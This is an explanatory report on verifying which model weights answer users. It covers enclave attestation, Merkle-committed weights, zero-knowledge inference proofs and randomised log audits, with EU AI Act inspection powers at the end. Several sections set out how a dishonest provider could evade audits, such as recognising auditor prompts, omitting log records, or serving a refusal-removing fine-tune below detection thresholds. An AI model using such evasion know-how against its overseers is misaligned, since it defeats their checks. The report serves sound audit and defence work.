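Matching a provider's files to the recorded hash doesn't show an auditor which weights produced a particular answer. Secure hardware can link an answer to its weights by signing a statement about the program and weights it has loaded. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that the recorded weights produced the answer, without revealing them. The client needs only a short recorded value for either check, whereas a replay check requires the weights themselves.

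*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. For example, it would help a developer notice an insider tampering with a model.

### Measured start-up

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a section of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operator's. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. The operator can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read or alter what runs inside it. Recent graphics chips such as NVIDIA's H100 can work as part of an enclave.

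While the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the kernel's settings. The resulting hash m is the measurement. The chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified, which produces the attestation:

m = H(firmware, kernel, kernel settings)

attestation = Sign(m, K, n)

Here K is a public key that the enclave has just created, and n is a random number from the client. The client checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that m equals the recorded measurement. It also checks that n is the number it sent, so that the provider can't reuse an old attestation. It then uses K to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Without this step, a provider could present a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

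The encrypted connection provides evidence only to the client. If the client may want to show the answer to a regulator later, the enclave also has to sign the prompt and the answer.

This measurement does not yet cover the weights. The enclave reads them after start-up from a disk that the operator controls, so m is the same whichever weights are on the disk.

### Tying the weights to the measurement

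Tinfoil, a company that runs models in enclaves, describes Modelwrap in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (2026). Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights, and packs it into a read-only disk image. It then splits the image into 4 KB blocks and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, whose 32-byte root is the public commitment.

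Tinfoil puts this root in the kernel's settings, which the measurement covers. When the serving program reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes each block and checks the hashes up the tree to the root. If a single bit differs, the program gets an error instead of the data. The attestation therefore covers the root and the code that enforces it, even though the enclave has not loaded any weights when the chip signs. Android phones have protected their system software in a similar way since 2013.

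Modelwrap checks each disk block as the serving program reads it. This is stronger than checking a signature on the weight files before loading them because, as Tinfoil points out, the software that hosts the enclave could change the disk's contents after the signature check and before the program reads them.

The check adds little overhead. Each node of the tree joins 128 hashes, so the tree for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, needs only four levels for its 135 million blocks and adds about 0.8% to the storage. Building the image took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with verification, but this normally happens only once, when the server starts. After that, the weights are in the graphics chip's memory, so dm-verity does no further checks.

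The enclave itself also slows the model. On an H100, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of throughput with one request at a time and 3% with 64 at once. A busy service, which processes many requests together, would therefore lose little throughput.

For a public model, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same files and compare the root with the one in the attestation. For a closed model, customers can confirm only that the root stays the same from day to day. They can't connect that root to an evaluation unless the evaluator computed the root from the copy it tested and signed the result.

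Modelwrap's root covers disk blocks instead of each tensor's numbers, so it can change even if the weights stay the same. An evaluator should therefore record it alongside the root recommended earlier for comparing files.

### What the client has to trust

A valid attestation shows that a particular program started, but not that the program answers every request with the recorded model. It could load the recorded weights and then fetch a small fine-tune from the network, or pass some requests to another machine. The auditor has to read the program's source code, build it and confirm that the build produces the measurement m, or trust someone else who has. This check has to be repeated after every software update.

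The client also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Song adds that the method works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A provider that serves some of its traffic on those chips could therefore attest to only the rest.

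Physical attacks are a particular concern in an audit because the party under suspicion may own the data centre. Researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can place a device on the wires between the processor and its memory, observe the traffic, and in some cases recover the keys used to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can sign an attestation for a program that never ran. Manufacturers have generally not claimed that their enclaves prevent these attacks, partly because cloud customers usually trust the data centre's guards. A regulator that relies on attestation would therefore need some control over the machines, such as tamper-evident seals or inspections.

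### How a proof checks a computation

A client who verifies a zero-knowledge proof doesn't have to trust the provider's chips. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, answers a request as usual, and then computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. The client verifies the proof using the commitment, the prompt and the answer. A zkSNARK is a short proof of this kind that the client can check without exchanging further messages with the provider.

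The client can check the computation without repeating it because of a property of polynomials. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying two lists of numbers and adding up the products. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5 and the activations are 2 and 4, so the correct sum is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Each list can be written as a straight line that gives its first number at x = 0 and its second at x = 1:

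w(x) = 3 + 2x,  a(x) = 2 + 2x

The provider sends the product of the two lines:

g(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x²

The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26, then picks a random x, say 7, and computes g(7) = 272. The commitment forces the provider to give the true value w(7) = 17, and the proof for the previous layer does the same for a(7) = 16. Since 17 × 16 = 272, the client accepts.

If the provider had used the weights 3 and 4, it would have got 22, and might have sent 6 + 8x + 2x², which adds up correctly to 22. At x = 7 this gives 160 instead of 272, so the client would reject it. A wrong polynomial of this degree can agree with the right one at no more than two values of x. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime p and choose x among p values, so a false sum passes this step with probability at most 2/p.

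This method is called the sumcheck protocol. For longer lists, it takes one round for each halving of the list, so 4,096 products need 12 rounds. To avoid exchanging messages with the client, the provider derives each x from a hash of the messages so far, and it can't predict that hash before fixing those messages. Random masks keep revealed values such as 17 from disclosing anything about the weights. For functions that are not sums of products, such as the exponential in the softmax formula, many systems prove that each input and its output appear as a pair in a public table.

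### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype from the company's Frontier Red Team and researchers at institutions including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The proving work grows with the number of active parameters rather than the total.

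Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. For each request, FlashProve runs after the model has answered and processes all the tokens together, as in prefill. It streams the weights from ordinary memory, so it can run on a single H100 with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory.

| Requests proved together | Tokens per second |
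|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 |
| 24 | 111.2 |
| 64 | 123.3, but unreliable on chips with 80 GB |

Proving a batch of 24 requests takes between 221 and 226 seconds. A customer could read the answer at once but would wait nearly four minutes for the proof. If the provider proved the request alone, the wait would be about one minute. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, or about 18 KB per token. Verifying it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a customer can do it on an ordinary computer. The customer also downloads about 6.5 MB once for each commitment.

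*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds when it proves a full batch.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that proving with FlashProve took about 72 times the GPU time of serving the same model with vLLM on eight H100s, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Song notes that the comparison is with prefill. Karvonen and colleagues found that decoding commonly has a third to a fifth of prefill's throughput, so proving would probably take closer to 15 to 30 times the GPU time of generating the same text. At the published ratios of 72 and 94, a provider that proved one request in 1,000 would add 7% to 9% to its GPU time.

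The limit of 1,024 tokens per request restricts the audit more than the cost does. A long system prompt or a single answer from a reasoning model can exceed it. Evaluations of hacking ability far exceed it, because the model works through many steps and reads the output of other programs.

The proof also covers only one numerical version of the model. Anthropic used public 4-bit weights for Maverick, so the commitment would not support an evaluation of the 16-bit version. Proof systems also calculate with integers, while serving programs normally use floating point. Song points out that FlashProve, like earlier full proofs, covers an integer version of the model, which can diverge from the served one on long texts or when two tokens have nearly equal scores. An honest provider could then be unable to prove an answer it returned.

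A failure of this kind can also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends partly on the hidden activations. A customer who saw enough failures could learn something about those activations. A provider could avoid both problems by serving the integer version itself, but then the evaluators should have tested that version too.

An auditor also has to check which decoding rule the statement being proved specifies. Under greedy decoding, the provider must show that each token had the highest logit. If the provider samples, the statement must also fix the random numbers, for the same reason a replay check needs a known seed.

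FlashProve can't help customers yet. Syzov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Is Working on a System to Confirm the Identity of AI Models* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

### Formal proofs and running code

A mistake in a proof system could let a provider prove something false. The risk seemed higher here because Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and its design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore proved three properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Completeness means the client accepts honest proofs, soundness means a provider has almost no chance of proving a false statement, and zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

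The release includes two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem, but it is slow. The other is a fast C++ program for everyday use. It agreed with the Lean program on every test proof, but the tests can't rule out a false proof that only the C++ program would accept. A regulator who checks few proofs could use the Lean program instead.

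Pogorelec also reports that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code) and that Anthropic doesn't promise they match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and decide whether they express what a customer wants to know. The program that produces the proofs hasn't been formally verified. A bug in it can't make a sound checker accept a false statement, but it could expose information about the weights, so the provider has more to lose from it than the auditor.

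Such gaps have already appeared in a similar project. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to use Lean to verify core parts of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly. Gunton, writing on the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM site, concludes that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but also describes known limitations and further gaps found later.

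### Other proofs of the whole computation

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach on smaller models. Earlier systems had proved a single token or only parts of the computation, such as softmax. Repeating the whole generation process inside a proof would take a lot of computation, because either the work would grow with the square of the text's length or the proof would have to simulate a computer's memory. DeepProve instead uses sumcheck and lookup tables to prove that the finished text is the correct output.

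Gailly and colleagues report proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which they estimate is 20 to 60 times faster than the previous best. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Dividing the work among several machines raised the proving speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding, claiming it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical for language models. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable ran its benchmarks on a single H100 and labels them alpha results. Its system accepts texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, roughly 16 times FlashProve's limit, and converts the matrix multiplications to integer arithmetic. Attestable describes both restrictions as temporary.

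*Sable* (2026) addresses the mismatch between the proved model and the served one. Its proofs cover the exact bits that its own serving program computes, so an honest answer should always have a proof. After a one-time compilation of about 24 minutes, a proof for a text of roughly 4,000 tokens took 92 seconds. The version that would hide the weights doesn't exist yet, so the method suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

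Splitting the proof by layers can shorten the wait. *NanoZK* (2026) commits to the activations between layers and produces a separate proof for each layer. If enough machines work in parallel, the total time is the time to generate the answer plus the time to prove the slowest layer. The proofs take up about 6.9 KB per layer for models with up to 768 activations per token, while Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096.

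### Proving only part of the computation

A provider can avoid most of the computation needed for a proof if the client accepts a random check of a few steps. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider puts all the intermediate numbers of a computation into a Merkle tree and sends the client the root. The client picks random paths from the output back to the input. For each number on a path, the provider reveals the numbers and weights that went into it, and the client recomputes that number.

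On Llama 2 7B, committing to the numbers took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB.

A single check can miss a substitution, so Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits with many queries, where the chance of detection grows with each check, and for providers who would be penalized if caught. They tried three ways of fabricating the intermediate numbers, and all three failed. Their security argument holds only if models that behave differently also have clearly different intermediate numbers, which may not be true of a lightly fine-tuned model.

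These proofs are also a problem for closed models, because each audit reveals part of the model. About half of each proof consists of weights and the hashes that authenticate them. If Llama 2 7B is stored at 16 bits per weight, about 8,000 proofs would contain as many bytes as the whole model, though some weights would appear more than once.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) also checks selected numbers against committed ones. Its prover took 94.7 milliseconds on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters, and slightly longer on a Llama 2 model with 13 billion. Mixtral was faster despite its size because only its active experts produce numbers to commit to. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) takes techniques that hide a customer's data from the provider and uses them for verification as well. One of its protocols was about 15 times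 faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama 2 7B, but it gives weaker guarantees.

Song's FlashProve-Next, which despite its name comes from an independent researcher and not from Anthropic, combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The serving program runs unchanged in floating point and records the numbers that pass between steps. Afterwards the provider proves only k randomly chosen steps, and each must agree with the committed weights to within a declared rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the probability that at least one of the k steps exposes it is

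1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance of escaping detection is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A hash of the provider's own messages determines which steps are checked, so a dishonest provider can change its messages slightly and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the chance of a false proof passing to 2⁻⁴¹. The system checks three groups of 105 steps, 315 in all.

The choice of σ matters for a safety audit. At the default of 0.5, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, without violating the guarantee. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 2,073 steps and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song chose the default with money-saving cheats in mind, such as routing to a smaller model, which makes nearly every step wrong. A fine-tune that removes refusals doesn't need to save computation. If it changed two of a model's 36 layers, about 6% of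 the steps would be altered, which is below even the 0.1 limit.

Song's honest test runs produced no false alarms in 3.8 million comparisons. But proving one response from Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds with 153 checked steps. Song also has not yet completed the argument that this faster version of the system hides the weights.

| System | Model tested | Proving time or speed | Main limitation for an audit |
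|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 tokens per second | 1,024 tokens per request |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 tokens per second | Slow, though more machines help |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | One check can miss a substitution; each reveals some weights |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds per response | No guarantee against small changes |

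### Proving an evaluation score

A proof about a deployed answer is useful to a regulator only if the evaluation is tied to the same commitment to the model's weights. An evaluator who tests a closed model through an endpoint is as uncertain as a customer about which model is answering, since a company could raise its score by using a more expensive model for the test questions.

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that the developer prove the model's test score. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment c to the weights, runs the model on a set of test questions and produces a proof for each output. It publishes the proofs together as a certificate that the model with commitment c earned score s on those questions. When the developer later serves the model, it proves each answer against the same c, so a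 customer can confirm that the certificate applies to the model that answered, without anyone outside the company seeing the weights.

In 2024, proving answers cryptographically was practical only for much smaller models. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 test answers of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The proofs would take up 19 GB, and checking them one after another would take under five hours. That is little time and storage for an evaluation, although the tests would have to fit within the token limit.

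A certificate of this kind can be correct and still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that certify a model's accuracy or fairness on a fixed test set. A developer who can prepare for that set can choose training data that makes the model behave well on the test set and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model certified at over 99% accuracy got less than 30% on new samples from the same distribution. The proofs contained no error and the developer never replaced the model, so every later proof would correctly show that the certified weights had produced the answer.

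Luck and colleagues define stricter security requirements, under which a certificate must also apply to new data from the same distribution, and give a general protocol that meets them. An auditor can apply the same idea by drawing the test questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. In the example, twenty new questions would have been enough, because a model with 30% accuracy has about 1 chance in 23,000 of answering 15 or more correctly, while one with 99% accuracy would almost always do so.

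## Choosing which answers to check and what to do with an alarm

If the provider knows which requests come from the auditor, it can answer those with the evaluated model and use a cheaper or altered one for everybody else. Even a perfect test of the auditor's answers would not detect this substitution.

Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software that inferred from the steering, speed and air pressure when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The software switched the emission controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratories' instruments worked correctly, but researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving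 them on ordinary roads.

A model provider can look for similar clues. Cai and colleagues suggest that it could match incoming prompts to known test questions by exact text or by similarity of meaning. The genuine model could then answer those prompts and supply log-probabilities if the auditor asks for them. The provider could also substitute another model less often when it sees repeated prompts. Zhu and colleagues allow for routing that depends on a customer's earlier requests as well as the current prompt. The account, payment details and network address can also identify an auditor.

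A provider can ruin an audit without recognising every request the auditor sends. If the provider substitutes a share r of ordinary answers and recognises a share a of the auditor's requests, the auditor sees substitution at a rate of only r(1 − a). A provider that substitutes half its answers but recognises 98% of audit requests looks like one that substitutes 1%. Even with a test that never makes a mistake, the auditor would then need 299 requests for a 95% chance of catching it, instead of the 5 needed if the provider recognised none. A more sensitive test can't reduce that number, so the auditor has to make the requests harder to recognise.

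### Requests that look ordinary

The simplest remedy is to send prompts like those customers send. *API-TAIL* drew its prompts from real chatbot conversations, programming tasks and mathematics, in English and Chinese. But the conversations came from WildChat, a public collection that a provider can download and search for matches. An auditor who expects deception should write new prompts or reword old ones, and use each only once, which the rank test allows.

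*KBF* (2026) uses harmless factual questions that the auditor can keep replacing. The questions must be moderately difficult, because most models know the common facts and even the reference model answers very obscure questions inconsistently. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions tested and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a test with a 17% rate would have a 5% chance of raising no alarm in any of them. Factual questions would also probably miss a fine-tune that removes refusals without changing what the model knows.

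This advice is harder to follow in a safety audit, because requests for dangerous help stand out from ordinary traffic and many providers already screen for them. Spreading the requests over many accounts makes them less conspicuous, but they still differ from what most users send.

Customers can let the auditor use their accounts or hand over past conversations. An auditor with the reference model can score the answers in those conversations without sending anything to the provider, so the provider has no audit request to recognise. Customers' accounts can also reveal changes aimed at particular people or regions. However, volunteers are not a random sample, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to come forward and a company with confidential data may refuse.

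### Drawing from a log of all traffic

A stronger remedy is for the auditor to choose which answers to check after the provider has given them. For every request, the provider keeps the record that a replay check needs. Every hour, it puts the records in a Merkle tree and sends the auditor the root and the number of records. The auditor then draws record numbers at random, and the provider opens only those records. The provider can't have treated them specially, because nobody knew which ones the auditor would draw.

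The draw should use a source of randomness that neither side controls. The auditor also has to count as a failure any record that the provider can't or won't open, because otherwise the provider could deliberately lose the records that would expose it.

If a share r of the logged answers is substituted and each check catches a substitution with probability d, one random check succeeds with probability rd. All n checks fail with probability (1 − rd)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one substitution is

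P = 1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives the number of checks:

| Share substituted | Checks needed, d = 1 | Checks needed, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

For small shares, the required number of checks is close to 3/(rd). The number of answers in the log hardly affects it, so 299 checks are as effective for a service with a million answers a day as for one with a billion.

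The formula leaves out false alarms. If a check wrongly fails 1% of genuine answers, running it on 299 answers from an honest provider will produce at least one failure 95% of the time. The formula gives the same chance of catching a provider that substitutes 1% of its answers. A single failure can therefore be treated as proof only if the check almost never fails by accident, as with a bit-exact replay or a cryptographic proof. With a statistical check, the auditor has to compare the number of failures with the number honest providers produce.

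To catch rare but dangerous substitutions, the auditor should draw from the sensitive topics rather than the whole log. Suppose 0.1% of requests concern biology and the provider substitutes half of those answers. Substituted answers then make up 0.05% of the log, and the auditor needs 5,990 perfect checks when drawing from the whole log but only 5 when drawing from the biology requests. The auditor should pick the topics after receiving the root and should not rely on the provider's own labels, since a provider could label the substituted answers as another topic.

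The chance of detection also grows as checks accumulate. If 1% of answers are substituted, 29 checks a month have a 25% chance of catching at least one in any one month and a 97% chance over a year. Cankaya designs for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which cheats only where it is unlikely to be caught. The yearly figure may deter such a provider if the penalty outweighs a year of savings.

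### What a missing record does

All of this covers only the answers in the log. A provider that substitutes 5% of its answers and leaves exactly those out will pass any number of checks. If the auditor knows only that at least a share c of the traffic is in the log, and the checks limit substitution within the log to r, the limit for the whole service is

(1 − c) + c · r

With c = 95% and r = 1%, that comes to 5.95%. More checks can lower r but can't bring the total below 5%.

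The auditor therefore has to test the log itself. The provider can sign a receipt for each answer, which the customer keeps. The auditor then collects some receipts and asks the provider to show that each one is in the tree. If 1% of records are missing, 299 randomly chosen receipts give a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If the receipts include a hash of the text, they also expose a provider that sends the customer one answer and logs another. Receipts don't help if the provider can guess which customers cooperate with the auditor. The auditor can also compare the log with the number of tokens the provider billed, which is a cruder check but doesn't depend on customers' cooperation.

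Exact replay can reveal some omissions too. If the provider left one request in a batch out of the log, a replay with the logged batch size will usually round differently. But Cankaya found that batches of neighbouring sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and that in prefill the batch size stopped mattering for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Replay can't reveal requests that went to a machine missing from the log. To detect those, Cankaya points to devices on the network cable that record what enters and leaves a server.

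A complete log creates a privacy problem because it contains people's conversations. Publishing only the root keeps most of them from the auditor, but the provider still has to store them, which some providers now promise not to do. A regulator could have the replay run on the provider's premises and limit storage to a few weeks, though older answers could then no longer be investigated.

### How many alarms are correct

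Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 2% are dishonest, with a test whose power is 0.69, the figure for *API-TAIL* on long Qwen answers with 10% substituted, and whose false-alarm rate is 0.05. The test flags about 13.8 of the 20 dishonest endpoints and 49 of the 980 honest ones. The share of flags that are correct is

13.8 / (13.8 + 49) = 22%

Nearly four out of five accusations would be wrong, even though the test wrongly flags only 5% of honest endpoints. Even if it caught every dishonest endpoint (a power of 1), only 29% of accusations would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. *API-TAIL* is designed to keep that rate at or below 5%, and the highest rate measured at an honest endpoint in that setting was 0.2%, which would make 88% of accusations correct. But that measurement excluded endpoints known to add their own system prompts or ignore the requested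 temperature, which a regulator would also encounter.

The 2% is also an assumption, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. If 40% of a group of unofficial resellers were dishonest, 90% of the original test's flags would be correct. An auditor should therefore worry more about a flag at an anonymous reseller than about the same flag at a provider with a long clean record.

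### Faults that look like substitution

Endpoints can also fail a test repeatedly when nobody has replaced the model. Moonshot AI built a tool that compares other companies' deployments of its Kimi K2 model with its own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool sends a fixed set of prompts, checks when the model calls outside tools and the form of those calls, and compares the results with saved ones from Moonshot's service.

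A developer ran this check on vLLM with the published Kimi K2 weights and described the result in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. Out of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's two official endpoints made 1,286 and 1,301 valid tool calls, while the vLLM deployment made 218. An auditor who saw only those numbers might well have concluded that a much weaker model was answering.

Most of the failures came from the chat template. vLLM dropped a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. In some conversations, vLLM also converted an empty message into a list, which the template printed into the prompt as stray symbols. Separately, the program that reads the model's tool calls discarded valid calls if their labels were in a slightly different format. After the fixes, the deployment made 1,007 valid calls. Another 318 were invalid, partly because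 the model called tools that weren't in the request. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls with a separate component, so the official results had never measured the weights alone.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong sampling settings. In response, the company set a fixed temperature on its own service and, before running any benchmark, now tests whether the provider enforces the right settings. It also found widespread differences between official and third-party services. Its newer set of tests includes long mathematical answers, because short ones can hide cache bugs and the effects of quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

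In the November 2025 results of Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,703 tool calls when served by the provider Fireworks, all in the correct format, and 1,958 on Moonshot's own endpoint. The gap remains unexplained, since the counts alone aren't enough to tell whether settings, software or weights caused it. The prompts are also public, so the verifier is much better at helping a willing provider find faults than at catching a dishonest one.

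In 2025, faults in Anthropic's own service made Claude's answers worse. Users complained in August and early September, and some suspected that the company was saving money. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic blamed bugs and denied ever intentionally lowering quality because of demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate faults. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of them in the worst hour. Another corrupted token selection on Google's TPU chips. The third, a compiler error, caused the token-selection bug mentioned earlier and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

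The misrouting shows how much an audit can depend on when and where it takes place. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that it began on 5 August with about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and grew after a routine load-balancing change on 29 August. With checks that never missed the fault, an auditor would have needed 373 random requests for a 95% chance of catching it in early August, and 18 in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud the share never rose above 0.18%, so the auditor would have needed at least 1,663 requests there. Follow-up messages also tended to return to the same wrong server, so 373 messages in one conversation would have been little more useful than a single random request.

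Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Outsiders had only the company's account of its motives, but some of the symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, pointed to a fault more than to a cheaper model. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

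An evaluation can miss a fault if it reaches the model by a different route than users do. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces a wave of complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a caching change that dropped earlier reasoning, and a system prompt meant to shorten answers. These changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not developers who called the model directly, so an auditor who tested only that direct endpoint would have missed them.

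### What to do after an alarm

The auditor should begin with checks that take little effort and can be done without accusing anyone, then move to those that require more access. Before contacting the provider, the auditor should save the raw answers, with their times, accounts and regions. Otherwise, a provider that has not been committing to a log may restore the right model and leave nothing to investigate.

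**Repeating the test with new prompts removes most false alarms.** In the example with 1,000 endpoints, a second independent test would again flag about 9.5 of the 13.8 flagged dishonest endpoints, but only 2.5 of the 49 flagged honest ones. About 80% of the remaining flags would be correct, but more than half of all dishonest endpoints would go undetected.

Repeating the test removes only false alarms that are due to chance. Suppose 10 of the honest endpoints use an unusual system prompt that makes them fail 99% of the time. They would fail the second test as well, and only about 44% of the remaining flags would be correct. A third round would lower this to about 40%, because more dishonest endpoints than honest ones would pass it.

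After an alarm, the auditor can ask the provider for its serving configuration and software versions, then run the reference model with them. If this reproduces the endpoint's answers, the configuration explains the alarm. This step would have exposed the template faults in Kimi K2. *AgentProv* (2026) found that providers' system prompts cause false alarms when text-based tests are used on honest providers. It instead compares which tools the model chooses, and detected a difference in all 630 pairs of model versions tested.

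A dishonest provider could invent a configuration that explains the results, so the auditor should compare the reported configuration with the one the provider registered earlier. An honest explanation may still reveal a breach. For example, if the provider has added a system prompt that weakens the model's refusals, the evaluation no longer describes what users get, even though the weights are unchanged.

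**Replaying logged answers.** The auditor replays answers logged during the period of the alarm, including the ones that looked wrong, plus a random sample of the rest. If the activations match the reference model's but the tokens differ from the ones it would have produced, the cause is probably in the sampling, or another model wrote the text. If the activations differ by more than the declared hardware and software can explain, the weights are suspect. An intermittent fault like Anthropic's misrouting is easier to find this way than by sending new requests, because the log also records which server answered.

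The inspector hashes the weight files on the machines that produced the failed answers and compares the hashes with the evaluation record. A mismatch doesn't show who made the change or why. The inspector would have found one at Prime Intellect, for example, even though the provider there was the victim.

This order suits a dispute over quality or price. But when an endpoint suddenly starts answering requests for help with weapons, the auditor should ask the provider to hash the deployed weights immediately and to suspend the endpoint if they don't match. A false alarm then causes a short interruption, while working through every step first could leave a dangerous model online for days.

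## Checks on deployed models in law and international agreements

A regulator can hash the deployed weights or suspend an endpoint only if the law allows it. The most detailed powers so far come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the documents that put it into practice.

The Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider is usually the developer. A company that only hosts someone else's open-weight model is often not a provider, although it runs the model and could change it.

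### What the European Commission can inspect

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, on the same day it also gained the power to demand documents and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the AI Act, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. The Office therefore has no general mandate to inspect every deployment on a schedule.

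The *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's endpoint, source code, weights and host machines, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. Its inspectors could use the weights and host machines to compare deployed files with a recorded hash, and the system's state to collect activations for a replay check.

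The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the inspectors' requests. This keeps the developer from learning what the inspectors tested, but it may help a dishonest developer recognise their requests, which come from the account or machine with logging switched off. The developer could then send those requests to the reference model. To avoid this, the Commission would have to check answers that other customers received, but the regulation's article on access doesn't require developers to keep records of past answers.

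In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A hash mismatch alone may not be enough evidence, since developers are allowed to change their models. Whether a particular change breaks a rule depends on how the law defines a modified model.

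### When a changed model counts as a new one

The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, covers a change after release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system modified in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment.

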